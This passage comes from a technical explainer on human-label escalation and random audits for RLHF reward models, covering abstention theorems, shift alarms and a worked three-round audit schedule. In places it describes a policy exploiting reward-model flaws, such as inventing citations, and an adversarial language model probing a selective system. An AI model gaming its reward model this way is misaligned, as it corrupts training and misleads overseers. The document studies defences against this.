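2. Answer if the model's confidence reaches the threshold, and otherwise abstain.
3. Use the feedback to score every threshold that would have led to the same decision. If the confidence is 0.7 and the system answers, every threshold up to 0.7 would have produced the same answer and the same feedback.
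4. Divide each score by the probability of getting that feedback, which is the same correction as in a random audit, plus a small constant that keeps the result stable. Then reduce the weights of the thresholds that did badly.

Step 3 makes much better use of the feedback than updating only the chosen threshold. With 1,000 thresholds, it makes the main term of the theoretical bound about 32 times smaller.

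Lee and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the selective risk exceeds the target by at most an amount that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of questions, as long as the system answers a reasonable share of them. The bound is weak for short sequences. If the system answers half the questions, then at 90 percent confidence the selective risk could be about 14 points above the target with 30,000 questions, and about 1.4 points above it with 3 million.

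The method did much better than this in experiments. In one, a language model played a user who asked questions about a series of passages, and the limit on selective risk was 10 percent. The selective risk fell to about 11 percent after 15,000 questions, compared with about 19 percent for a system that always answered. In another, a language model watched the system's decisions and tried to make it fail. It first asked hard questions, which made the system abstain more often, then mixed in easy questions on which the system had low confidence and hard ones on which it was overconfident. The selective risk stayed below the limit, which was 20 percent here.

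The limit applies to the whole sequence, so the error rate on one kind of question can still exceed it. Lee and colleagues mixed an easier and a harder set of questions in different proportions. Whatever the mix, the selective risk was about 5 to 7 percent on the easier set and 16 to 21 percent on the harder one. When 80 percent of the questions came from the harder set, the overall selective risk for GPT-5.4 was still 13.8 percent after 60,000 questions, above the 10 percent limit.

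To use this method for escalation, a developer would have to reverse it, because people label only the pairs that are escalated. A label on an escalated pair shows how every threshold would have done on that pair, but an accepted pair gets no label, so the developer can't tell whether the reward model got it wrong. If a pair's reward gap is above all the thresholds in use, its chance of getting a label is zero and the correction in step 4 fails. The developer could fix this by adding a threshold that escalates everything and always giving it at least a 5 percent chance of being used. Every pair would then have at least that chance of reaching a person, which amounts to a random audit. The published theorem doesn't cover this reversed version.

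### Looking at the new responses before judging them

The adaptive methods let some errors through before they adjust. During training, however, the policy produces its responses before the reward model judges them, so a developer can check them for problems first. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) shows how to use unlabelled test inputs to limit errors under any shift in the inputs.

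They begin with two reasons why a classifier must be able to abstain. First, some new inputs may be so different from the training data that nothing in it indicates the right answer. Second, almost any classifier gets at least one input wrong, and an adversary can submit only that input, which makes the error rate 100 percent.

Abstention alone isn't enough against an adversary. If the developer fixes the escalation rule in advance, the adversary needs to find only one response that the reward model misjudges and the rule accepts. A thousand copies of that response would each look acceptable, but a developer who sees the whole batch can notice that this kind of response has become unusually common.

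The algorithm, called Rejectron, turns this idea into a procedure:

1. Train a classifier on labelled examples from the old distribution.
2. Search for a second classifier that agrees with the first on the labelled examples but disagrees with it on many of the new inputs.
3. Abstain on every input where the two disagree.
4. Repeat until no remaining classifier disagrees with the first on more than a share ε of the new inputs.

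Suppose every citation in the labelled responses is genuine. The rules "prefer the response with more citations" and "prefer the response with more genuine citations" then fit the labels equally well. If the new policy starts to invent citations, the two rules give different judgments on many of its responses, so Rejectron sends those responses to people.

The error limit follows from the stopping rule. The correct classifier agrees with all the labels, so it is always among the candidates in step 2. If the first classifier were wrong on more than a share ε of the new inputs that it still accepts, the correct one would disagree with it on those inputs, and the algorithm couldn't stop. The algorithm rarely abstains on familiar inputs, because every candidate agrees with the first classifier on the old examples.

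The theorem uses the VC dimension d, which measures how flexible a family of classifiers is. It is the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With n labelled examples from the old distribution and n unlabelled ones from the new, define:

ε = √(8d × ln(2n) / n) + 8 × ln(16/δ) / n

With probability at least 1 − δ, the joint error rate on the new distribution is at most 2ε, and the classifier abstains on at most a fraction ε of inputs from the old distribution. If d = 10, n is one million and δ = 10 percent, the limits are 6.8 percent for errors and 3.4 percent for abstentions. A second theorem covers a fixed batch of inputs that an adversary chose after inspecting the trained classifier. This resembles the case where a policy trains against a fixed reward model and the developer then decides which of the policy's responses to escalate.

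### How much the developer may have to escalate

Rejectron limits abstentions on the old distribution, but no method can promise to abstain rarely on the new one. If every new response is unlike the old ones, escalating everything may be the only safe choice. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that:

abstention rate on new inputs ≤ abstention rate on old inputs + total variation distance

For best-of-16, the total variation distance is at most 0.78. If the rule abstains on 2 percent of the reference policy's responses, it may abstain on up to 2 + 78 = 80 percent of the selected ones. A second limit uses the density ratio. Abstentions on inputs that have become at most 16 times as likely make up at most 16 × 2 = 32 percent of new inputs. Every best-of-16 response meets that condition, so the rule abstains on at most 32 percent of the selected responses. The algorithm doesn't need the distance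 or the ratio as input. For a policy whose typical responses have become millions of times as likely, neither formula rules out escalating everything.

Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, use Chow's costs of 1 for an error and c for an abstention. Their method considers every classifier that fits the labels and chooses the abstentions that minimize the cost if the worst of those classifiers turns out to be correct. They prove that the expected cost is at most:

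c × total variation distance + 2d × log₂(3n) / n

With c = 0.2, d = 10, n = 100,000 and best-of-16, this limit is about 0.16, slightly less than the loss of 0.2 from escalating everything. A refined version of the theorem uses a cap on the density ratio. It removes the first term but multiplies the second by 16, which lowers the limit to about 0.06. The developer gets the smaller of the two limits without having to know the shift.

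### Why this is hard to apply to a reward model

Rejectron assumes that the correct judgments follow a rule the classifier could learn exactly, and that the labels contain no mistakes. Human preferences don't meet either condition. Goldwasser and colleagues show that if even the best rule the classifier could learn is wrong on a share η of cases, no method can guarantee a total of errors and abstentions much below √η. If η is 1 percent, √η is 10 percent.

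The number of labels required is another obstacle. Xu, Lu and colleagues' reward model represents each pair as 4,096 numbers, and a linear rule on that many features has a VC dimension of 4,096. The formula would require about 1.1 billion labelled pairs to limit errors to 5 percent. Real networks often generalize better than such formulas predict, but a developer who used fewer labels would be relying on experience instead of the theorem.

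Step 2 can also take too much computation. Goel, Shetty and Vasilyan (2024), in *Tolerant Algorithms for Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift*, note that earlier methods require solving problems that are hard even for linear rules. They give faster algorithms for linear rules, decision trees and a few other families, but only when the training inputs follow a simple distribution such as a bell curve. Nobody has shown that a language model's internal representations follow such a distribution.

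Goel and colleagues also study a simpler arrangement in which the system rejects a whole batch if it detects a shift. Some earlier algorithms of this kind could reject a batch after a tiny shift, while theirs tolerate a moderate one. For a reward model, rejecting a batch would mean pausing training until people had labelled new responses. These pauses could be frequent, since training is meant to change the policy.

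### Asking for help when an error can't be undone

All the limits so far allow some errors. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, study situations in which a single error may be irreparable, such as a fatal mistake in surgery. An agent receives inputs one at a time and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows it what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities.

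Small risks at each step reduce the product much more than they reduce an average. An agent with a 99.9 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe at every step has only a 37 percent chance of avoiding it for 1,000 steps (0.999 to the power of 1,000). The agent never observes these probabilities, so it can learn only from the mentor's answers.

Plaut and colleagues first prove that, in general, the agent must keep asking its mentor questions at a steady rate. If its questions become rarer over time, in some situations it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even though the mentor would certainly avoid one.

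To see why, divide the possible inputs into 10,000 sections, and suppose that knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help the agent find it in the others. The agent faces a million inputs and asks 1,000 questions, so at least 9,000 sections remain unexplored. In those sections it has to guess between two actions, and guessing wrong about half the time leads to roughly 450,000 mistakes. Even if each mistake has only a 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, the agent has about a 1 in 77,000 chance of avoiding one.

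Questions can become rare under two conditions:

- **A learnable mentor.** The mentor's behaviour must belong to a known family of rules that a standard algorithm could learn if mistakes were harmless. For many families, the inputs must also not concentrate too heavily in any one place.
- **Local generalization.** An action that the mentor recommends for one input must be almost as safe for similar inputs, with the extra risk at most proportional to the distance between them.

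The algorithm queries the mentor at random times to learn which rule the mentor follows. It also queries the mentor when the input is too far from every earlier query where the mentor chose the action the agent would take. The random queries keep the number of mistakes low, and the queries on unfamiliar inputs limit the harm from each mistake, because the agent acts alone only when the mentor has already chosen the same action in a similar case. Plaut and colleagues prove that the agent's total extra risk compared with the mentor and the share of inputs on which it queries the mentor both approach zero as the number of inputs grows.

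However, the approach can be extremely slow, and its rate depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe an input. The 2025 sequel improves the rate and extends the result to agents that must also earn a high reward when some actions are irreversible. The table shows the share of a million inputs on which the agent would ask, ignoring constants and logarithms in the bounds.

| Dimensions | Asks under the 2024 bound | Asks under the 2025 bound |
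|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

In the follow-up paper, Plaut and colleagues acknowledge that the algorithm isn't ready for practical use. It also needs a perfect measure of whether an input is unfamiliar, which is still a major open problem.

Local generalization may fail for a reward model. Two responses that differ only in whether a cited study exists can have nearly identical internal representations, even though a careful person would approve one and reject the other. A developer would need a representation that places them far apart, perhaps one that includes the result of a citation search.

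The damage from a wrong preference label can also usually be repaired, since the developer can return to an earlier version of the policy. The product objective is more relevant when a judge approves an action that can't be reversed. For ordinary training, the useful part of this work is combining random questions with questions about unfamiliar inputs, because each kind finds errors that the other would miss.

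In *Learning When Not to Learn*, Liaw and Plaut (2025) study an agent without a mentor, which can either act or abstain. Abstaining is always safe but teaches the agent nothing. They prove that if all inputs are far from familiar ones, no algorithm can reliably learn when acting is worthwhile, so the best choice is to abstain every time. The same problem arises when a developer discards uncertain pairs instead of sending them to people. The discarded pairs do no harm, but the reward model never gets better at judging them.

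### A falling acceptance rate as an alarm

A developer can watch for one sign of a shift without labels. Bar-Shalom, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2022), in *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, monitor how often a classifier's confidence is high enough for its prediction to be accepted. They use old inputs to choose ten confidence thresholds and calculate a lower limit on the acceptance rate at each. They then check a window of recent inputs and raise an alarm if the acceptance rates fall far enough below these limits.

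Several thresholds work better than one. In an example with photographs unlike the training images, the acceptance rate was still within its limit at a threshold meant to accept 90 percent, but it dropped the most at a threshold meant to accept about 40 percent.

They tested the alarm on rotated, noisy and deliberately altered images, among other shifts. With a standard image network, the alarm's score was higher for a shifted window than for an unshifted one 78 percent of the time for windows of 10 images, 88 percent for 20 and 95 percent for 50. The check is also fast because it needs only the ten thresholds and their limits, not the original data.

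For a reward model, the alarm could detect a policy that has begun to produce unfamiliar or closely matched responses. In the earlier example with two best-of-16 responses, the acceptance rate fell from 40 to 35 percent. A window of 1,000 pairs would probably reveal that drop, since chance moves the rate by only about 1.5 points. With 50 pairs, chance moves it by about 7 points, so the drop would be easy to miss.

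The alarm can't detect confident errors that leave the acceptance rate the same or raise it. It would not go off in the earlier example with one best-of-16 response and a fixed answer, because escalation almost stopped as the errors multiplied. A developer could add a second alarm for sudden rises in the acceptance rate, but successful training also raises it. Only labels on some of the accepted judgments can show whether the policy has improved or has found a flaw in the reward model.

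## How would an escalation rule run across rounds of training?

Random audits can reveal a reward model's confident errors, and short training steps can slow their growth. A developer who wants both has to fit them into a training schedule with a limited supply of human labels. The example below uses invented numbers.

### Three rounds of training

In each round, the policy produces 20,000 pairs of responses. People can label 2,000 pairs per round, and the developer wants a selective risk of at most 3 percent. A round runs as follows:

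1. The policy takes a limited training step and writes pairs of responses to new prompts.
2. The reward model judges every pair and provisionally accepts those with a reward gap of at least 2.
3. People label the pairs with smaller gaps.
4. People also label 300 of the accepted pairs, drawn at random, without seeing the reward model's choices.
5. If the audit supports the 3 percent limit, the developer uses the judgments for the next training step. If it doesn't, the developer first tightens the threshold or shortens the step.

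The policy learns nothing from a round's judgments until the audit is complete, so a failed audit can still prevent the damage.

The developer interprets an audit by calculating an upper confidence bound on the selective risk, here at 95 percent confidence. If the audit finds no errors in 300 judgments, the bound p solves (1 − p)^300 = 0.05, which gives p = 1.0 percent.

| Errors in 300 audits | Observed error rate | 95% upper bound on selective risk |
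|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 4 | 1.3% | 3.02% |
| 6 | 2.0% | 3.9% |

An audit can therefore contain at most 3 errors if it is to support a 3 percent limit.

In round 1, people label the 1,500 pairs with gaps below 2 and find no errors in the audit. The selective risk is at most about 1 percent, so the developer uses all 18,500 accepted judgments.

**Round 2.** The policy has changed, and 1,700 pairs now have gaps below 2. The developer audits 300 of the accepted pairs and finds 6 errors. That 2 percent rate is below the limit, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9 percent. The developer can use the same 300 labels to find a stricter threshold by fixed-sequence testing, provided it drew up the list of thresholds before the audit.

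| Smallest gap accepted | Audited pairs | Errors | 95% upper bound | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 120 | 0 | 2.5% | Pass |
| 3 | 240 | 2 | 2.6% | Pass |
| 2 | 300 | 6 | 3.9% | Fail |

With a threshold of 3, the reward model keeps about 14,640 of its 18,300 judgments. About 3,600 unlabelled pairs need a person to judge them, but people have already used all 2,000 labels.

In round 3, the developer retrains the reward model on the human labels, takes a shorter step and sets the threshold again. People label 1,600 uncertain pairs and find 3 errors in the audit. The bound is 2.6 percent, and the developer uses the other 18,400 judgments.

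A reward model that meets the limit will often fail an audit of 300 pairs. It fails about 85 percent of the time if its true selective risk is 2 percent, and about 35 percent of the time even if the risk is 1 percent. An audit of 1,000 pairs could contain up to 20 errors and still pass, so a reward model with a true risk of 2 percent would pass slightly more than half the time. But that audit would use half of the round's labels.

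The 95 percent confidence also applies to each round separately. Over three rounds, the chance of wrongly passing at least one audit could reach nearly 15 percent. To keep that chance below 5 percent across all three, the developer could allow at most 2 errors per audit. With 100 rounds, the developer could allow none.

### How long can a step be?

One answer is to cap density ratios. After round 1, the joint error rate is at most 0.92 percent, the 1.0 percent bound multiplied by the acceptance rate of 92.5 percent. If the next step makes no response more than 1.7 times as likely, no pair becomes more than 2.9 times as likely, and the joint error rate stays below 2.7 percent. With an acceptance rate of 91.5 percent in round 2, the selective risk is at most 2.9 percent.

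This is a very short step. In a 300-token response, each token's probability can rise by only 0.18 percent on average. Useful steps will usually be longer, so the developer has to rely on the next audit.

Meta arrived at a rougher rule through experience. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of a social chat model, with new human comparisons and retrained reward models along the way. Meta measured how often the reward model preferred a new version's responses to the previous version's. For version 12, this win rate was 70.7 percent on prompts from users but 43.7 percent on prompts from internal testing. In a test on real users, engagement depth (how much active users engaged with the product) fell by 2.9 percent.

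The team now keeps the win rate below 65 percent and aims for 60. It based that limit largely on one failure, and engagement doesn't show whether answers are correct. Still, a win rate that is high on one source of prompts and low on another is a useful warning, because a developer can see it before paying for labels.

### What should the policy learn while a label is pending?

If training reaches an escalated pair before a person has judged it, the developer has to leave the pair out, treat it as a tie or assume that the unfamiliar response is bad.

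Suppose the policy writes four responses to a prompt. Three are ordinary and have a reward of 1. The fourth is so unfamiliar that the reward model escalates every comparison involving it. The table shows the fourth response's advantage over the average of the other three.

| Treatment of the fourth response | If its true reward is 3 | If its true reward is −1 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct human label | +2 | −2 |
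| Left out, or counted as a tie | 0 | 0 |
| Pessimistic reward of 0 | −1 | −1 |

Leaving out pairs that are waiting for human judgment biases the policy towards prompts that are easy for the reward model. If 2,000 of the 20,000 pairs are medical, and half of those and 5 percent of the rest are waiting, the medical share of the training data falls from 10 to 5.5 percent.

A tie has a different effect in direct preference optimization, which doesn't use advantages. Labelling a pair a tie pulls the policy's preference between the two responses towards zero, which can undo something the policy had learned correctly, while leaving the pair out has no direct effect on that preference. Xu, Lu and colleagues also set the reward difference to zero for ties, but only after a stronger judge has compared the responses and found them equal.

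Pessimism protects the policy against overrated responses. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025) limit how far a policy can move, most tightly where its reward estimates are least certain. They simulate a choice among three options in which the worst has the noisiest estimate. The policy ends up worse than it started 39 percent of the time if it ignores the uncertainty, and 0.15 percent of the time if it accounts for it. They acknowledge that the cautious policy may gain less when the estimates are accurate. Their model assumes that the errors are independent and average to zero, which is unlikely when a policy has learned to exploit a flaw in the reward model.

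Over several rounds, a pessimistic reward also teaches the policy to stop writing unfamiliar responses, so people get fewer chances to discover that some are good. For most prompts, it seems better to leave a pending pair out until its label arrives. A pessimistic reward makes more sense when a bad answer could cause serious harm.

### When the rule asks for too many labels

A developer can't independently choose the error limit, the number of human labels and the number of pairs to use. In round 2, the first two were fixed, so the developer had to postpone or drop about 3,600 pairs. Accepting the reward model's judgments on them would have kept the data but exceeded the error limit.

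Leaving pairs in a queue for people to label later works only when the excess is temporary. If the rule requests 2,500 labels per round and people have time for 1,700 after the audit, the backlog grows by 800 pairs per round. After ten rounds it contains 8,000 pairs, nearly five rounds of work, and many of the responses come from earlier policies that training has since replaced. The developer could instead generate fewer pairs per round.

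If the developer has to drop some pairs from the queue, it needs a way to rank them. *Uncertainty-Guided Reward Labeling for Reinforcement Learning under Limited Feedback* (2026) proposes labelling cases that are uncertain and lead towards outcomes with high value under the current policy. It studies agents moving through a series of states, but the idea carries over to language models, where people could first label uncertain responses that training is about to make much more common.

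Such a ranking changes the mix of training data. To preserve the mix, the developer can choose pairs from the queue at random and give each label more weight, as DeSalvo and colleagues do when they query experts. If people can label 1,200 of 3,600 pairs, each chosen pair counts three times. This makes the estimates noisier but doesn't favour any kind of prompt.

### Who decides how many errors are acceptable?

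A selective risk of 3 percent allows about 550 wrong judgments among the 18,300 in round 2. No theorem can determine whether that is acceptable. In conformal policy control, a method by Prinster and colleagues, the user states a tolerated risk and the method turns it into a limit on the policy. People outside the laboratory can discuss a stated error rate more easily than the strength of a KL penalty.

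A loose limit saves the developer money, but users suffer many of the consequences, so someone responsible for the product's effects should also approve the limit before seeing the audits. If the developer raised the limit to 4 percent after round 2, the failed audit would pass without any change in the reward model.

Averages also count a clumsy joke and a fatal drug dose as equal errors. The developer could give severe errors more weight, but fewer minor errors could then still offset more dangerous ones. A separate limit on severe errors prevents this. Similarly, Nie and colleagues require each new version to pass a safety evaluation and adversarial testing before release, however engaging it is.

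Verifying a strict limit on severe errors takes many labels. To show with 95 percent confidence that severe errors affect at most 0.1 percent of accepted judgments, people would have to audit 2,995 pairs and find no severe errors. Suppose, however, that severe errors can occur only on medical prompts, which make up 5 percent of accepted pairs. A limit of 0.1 percent overall is then a limit of 2 percent on medical pairs, and 149 audits of medical pairs without a severe error are enough. The smaller audit is enough only if people have identified every kind of prompt where severe errors can occur.

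### Why retraining requires a new threshold

Retraining can stretch or shrink the reward gaps, so the old threshold may accept different pairs. Rescaling the gaps wouldn't fully solve the problem, because retraining also corrects some errors and introduces others. The bound for the old threshold applies only to the reward model before retraining.

The labels for the new threshold must again come from outside the reward model's training data. If the developer trained the reward model on the 300 audited pairs from round 2, testing it on those pairs again could show no errors and suggest a selective risk of at most 1 percent, even if the model was still wrong on 2 percent of new accepted pairs.

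In the example, the developer can add each round's audit labels to the training data after using them to set the threshold for that round. These labels are worth training on because they contain the reward model's confident errors, which most need correcting. Round 3 has a fresh audit, so its threshold doesn't depend on the earlier labels. A developer who wants to reuse old audits for calibration has to keep them out of the training data.

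### How repeated looks use up a guarantee

After the 6 errors in round 2, the developer might be tempted to audit another 300 pairs. If the second audit finds 4 errors, the total is 10 in 600, and the usual calculation gives an upper bound of 2.8 percent, which appears to meet the limit.

But the developer checked the results twice and would have stopped after the first audit if it had passed. To keep the total chance of a false pass at 5 percent, each check can have only a 2.5 percent chance of one. The bound then rises to just over 3 percent, and the combined audit fails.

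The same problem arises when a developer tests many reward models on the same labels or picks among many candidate policies. Dividing the 5 percent among 20 planned tests would allow only 1 error in each 300-pair audit.

That correction works if the developer learns only whether each model passed and stops at the first success. If the developer also sees which pairs each model got wrong and uses them to design the next one, the calibration set has in effect become training data.

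### Published systems that ask selectively

*Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes how the original RLHF method used several reward predictors and asked people to judge the comparisons on which the predictors disagreed most.

The method in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses a fixed threshold, like the example. It requests a stored preference label when the reward gap is below the threshold and otherwise trains on the model's own choice. One of the paper's formulas has the inequality reversed, but the written description and the number of queries support this reading. With a threshold of 1.5, the method used 32,000 of 62,000 labels and averaged 59.0 on six benchmarks, compared with 58.7 for training on all the labels.

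The number of labels was very sensitive to the threshold, rising from 16,000 to 43,000 when the threshold was raised from 1.0 to 1.8. The average score also did not show a serious loss in school mathematics, where the policy scored 20.4 percent with 16,000 labels, down from 27.9 percent before this training.

The closest match to the example is *AERO*, in which Singhal, Huang and Fayek (2026) train a policy and a reward model together. The policy writes 20 responses to each prompt, and 20 versions of the reward model vote for the best one. The system then automatically divides each batch of 128 prompts into those with high and low disagreement. A more powerful reward model, standing in for people, labels a pair of responses for each high-disagreement prompt, and the system labels the rest itself. Only the stand-in's labels are used to train the reward model, so it isn't trained on its own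 wrong labels.

For a policy with 1 billion parameters, the method used 27,300 labels, compared with 64,000 when the stand-in labelled every prompt, and the policy did better. For one with 8 billion parameters, it used 18,300 labels instead of 38,400. Choosing the same share of prompts at random gave worse results, which suggests that using disagreement to choose them helped. But *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) compared random and uncertainty-based choices of pairs with equal label budgets and found that random choice was hard to beat.

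Singhal and colleagues also audited 6,381 of the system's own labels during a separate run. The stand-in agreed with only 76.4 percent of them, so the selective risk was 23.6 percent, almost eight times the limit in the example. A policy can improve with labels that are right about three-quarters of the time, but agreement among the reward models didn't guarantee accuracy.

The method also discards pairs that look like near-ties, on the grounds that more knowledge wouldn't settle them. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) argues that near-ties are the most informative pairs to ask about. Which approach works better depends on whether the near-ties occur because the reward model hasn't learned enough or because people disagree.

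In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) instead request a label for every prompt but choose the two responses on which their reward models disagree most. With simulated human choices, their method matched ordinary RLHF with 200,000 labels using fewer than 20,000. Their reward model changes after every 64 labels, so a 300-pair audit would use as many labels as nearly five updates. They also tested retraining every 400 batches, or 25,600 labels, which would leave time for audits. But they note that shorter intervals improve performance, so a developer may have to accept slower learning to keep a threshold valid.

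None of these systems sets a limit on selective risk or adjusts its threshold after an audit. In the system that Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues built to correct a language model's labels, people do review a sample of the most confident labels at the start, less than 0.1 percent of the data.

| System | When it requests a label | Labels used | Check on accepted judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three-round example | Reward gap below a calibrated threshold | Up to 2,000 per 20,000 pairs | 300 random audits per round |
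| Ji and colleagues | Reward gap below 1.5 | 32,000 of 62,000 | None reported |
| Singhal and colleagues | High disagreement within the batch | 27,300, compared with 64,000 | One audit of 6,381 pairs, for evaluation only |
| Asghari and colleagues | Every prompt, for the pair with the most disagreement | Under 20,000, compared with 200,000 | Not needed, because every prompt gets a label |
| Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues | Reward model doubts the language model's label | 6 to 7% of the data | One initial check of under 0.1% of the data |

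The example's limit of 2,000 labels is tight by these standards. In AERO's run with the 1-billion-parameter policy, the stand-in labeled about 43 percent of prompts. At that rate, people would label roughly 8,500 of every 20,000 pairs. The share of prompts selected for the stand-in had no cap and ranged from 18.8 to 66.4 percent across batches. A team of annotators would need either extra workers for the busiest batches or a rule that drops the excess pairs.
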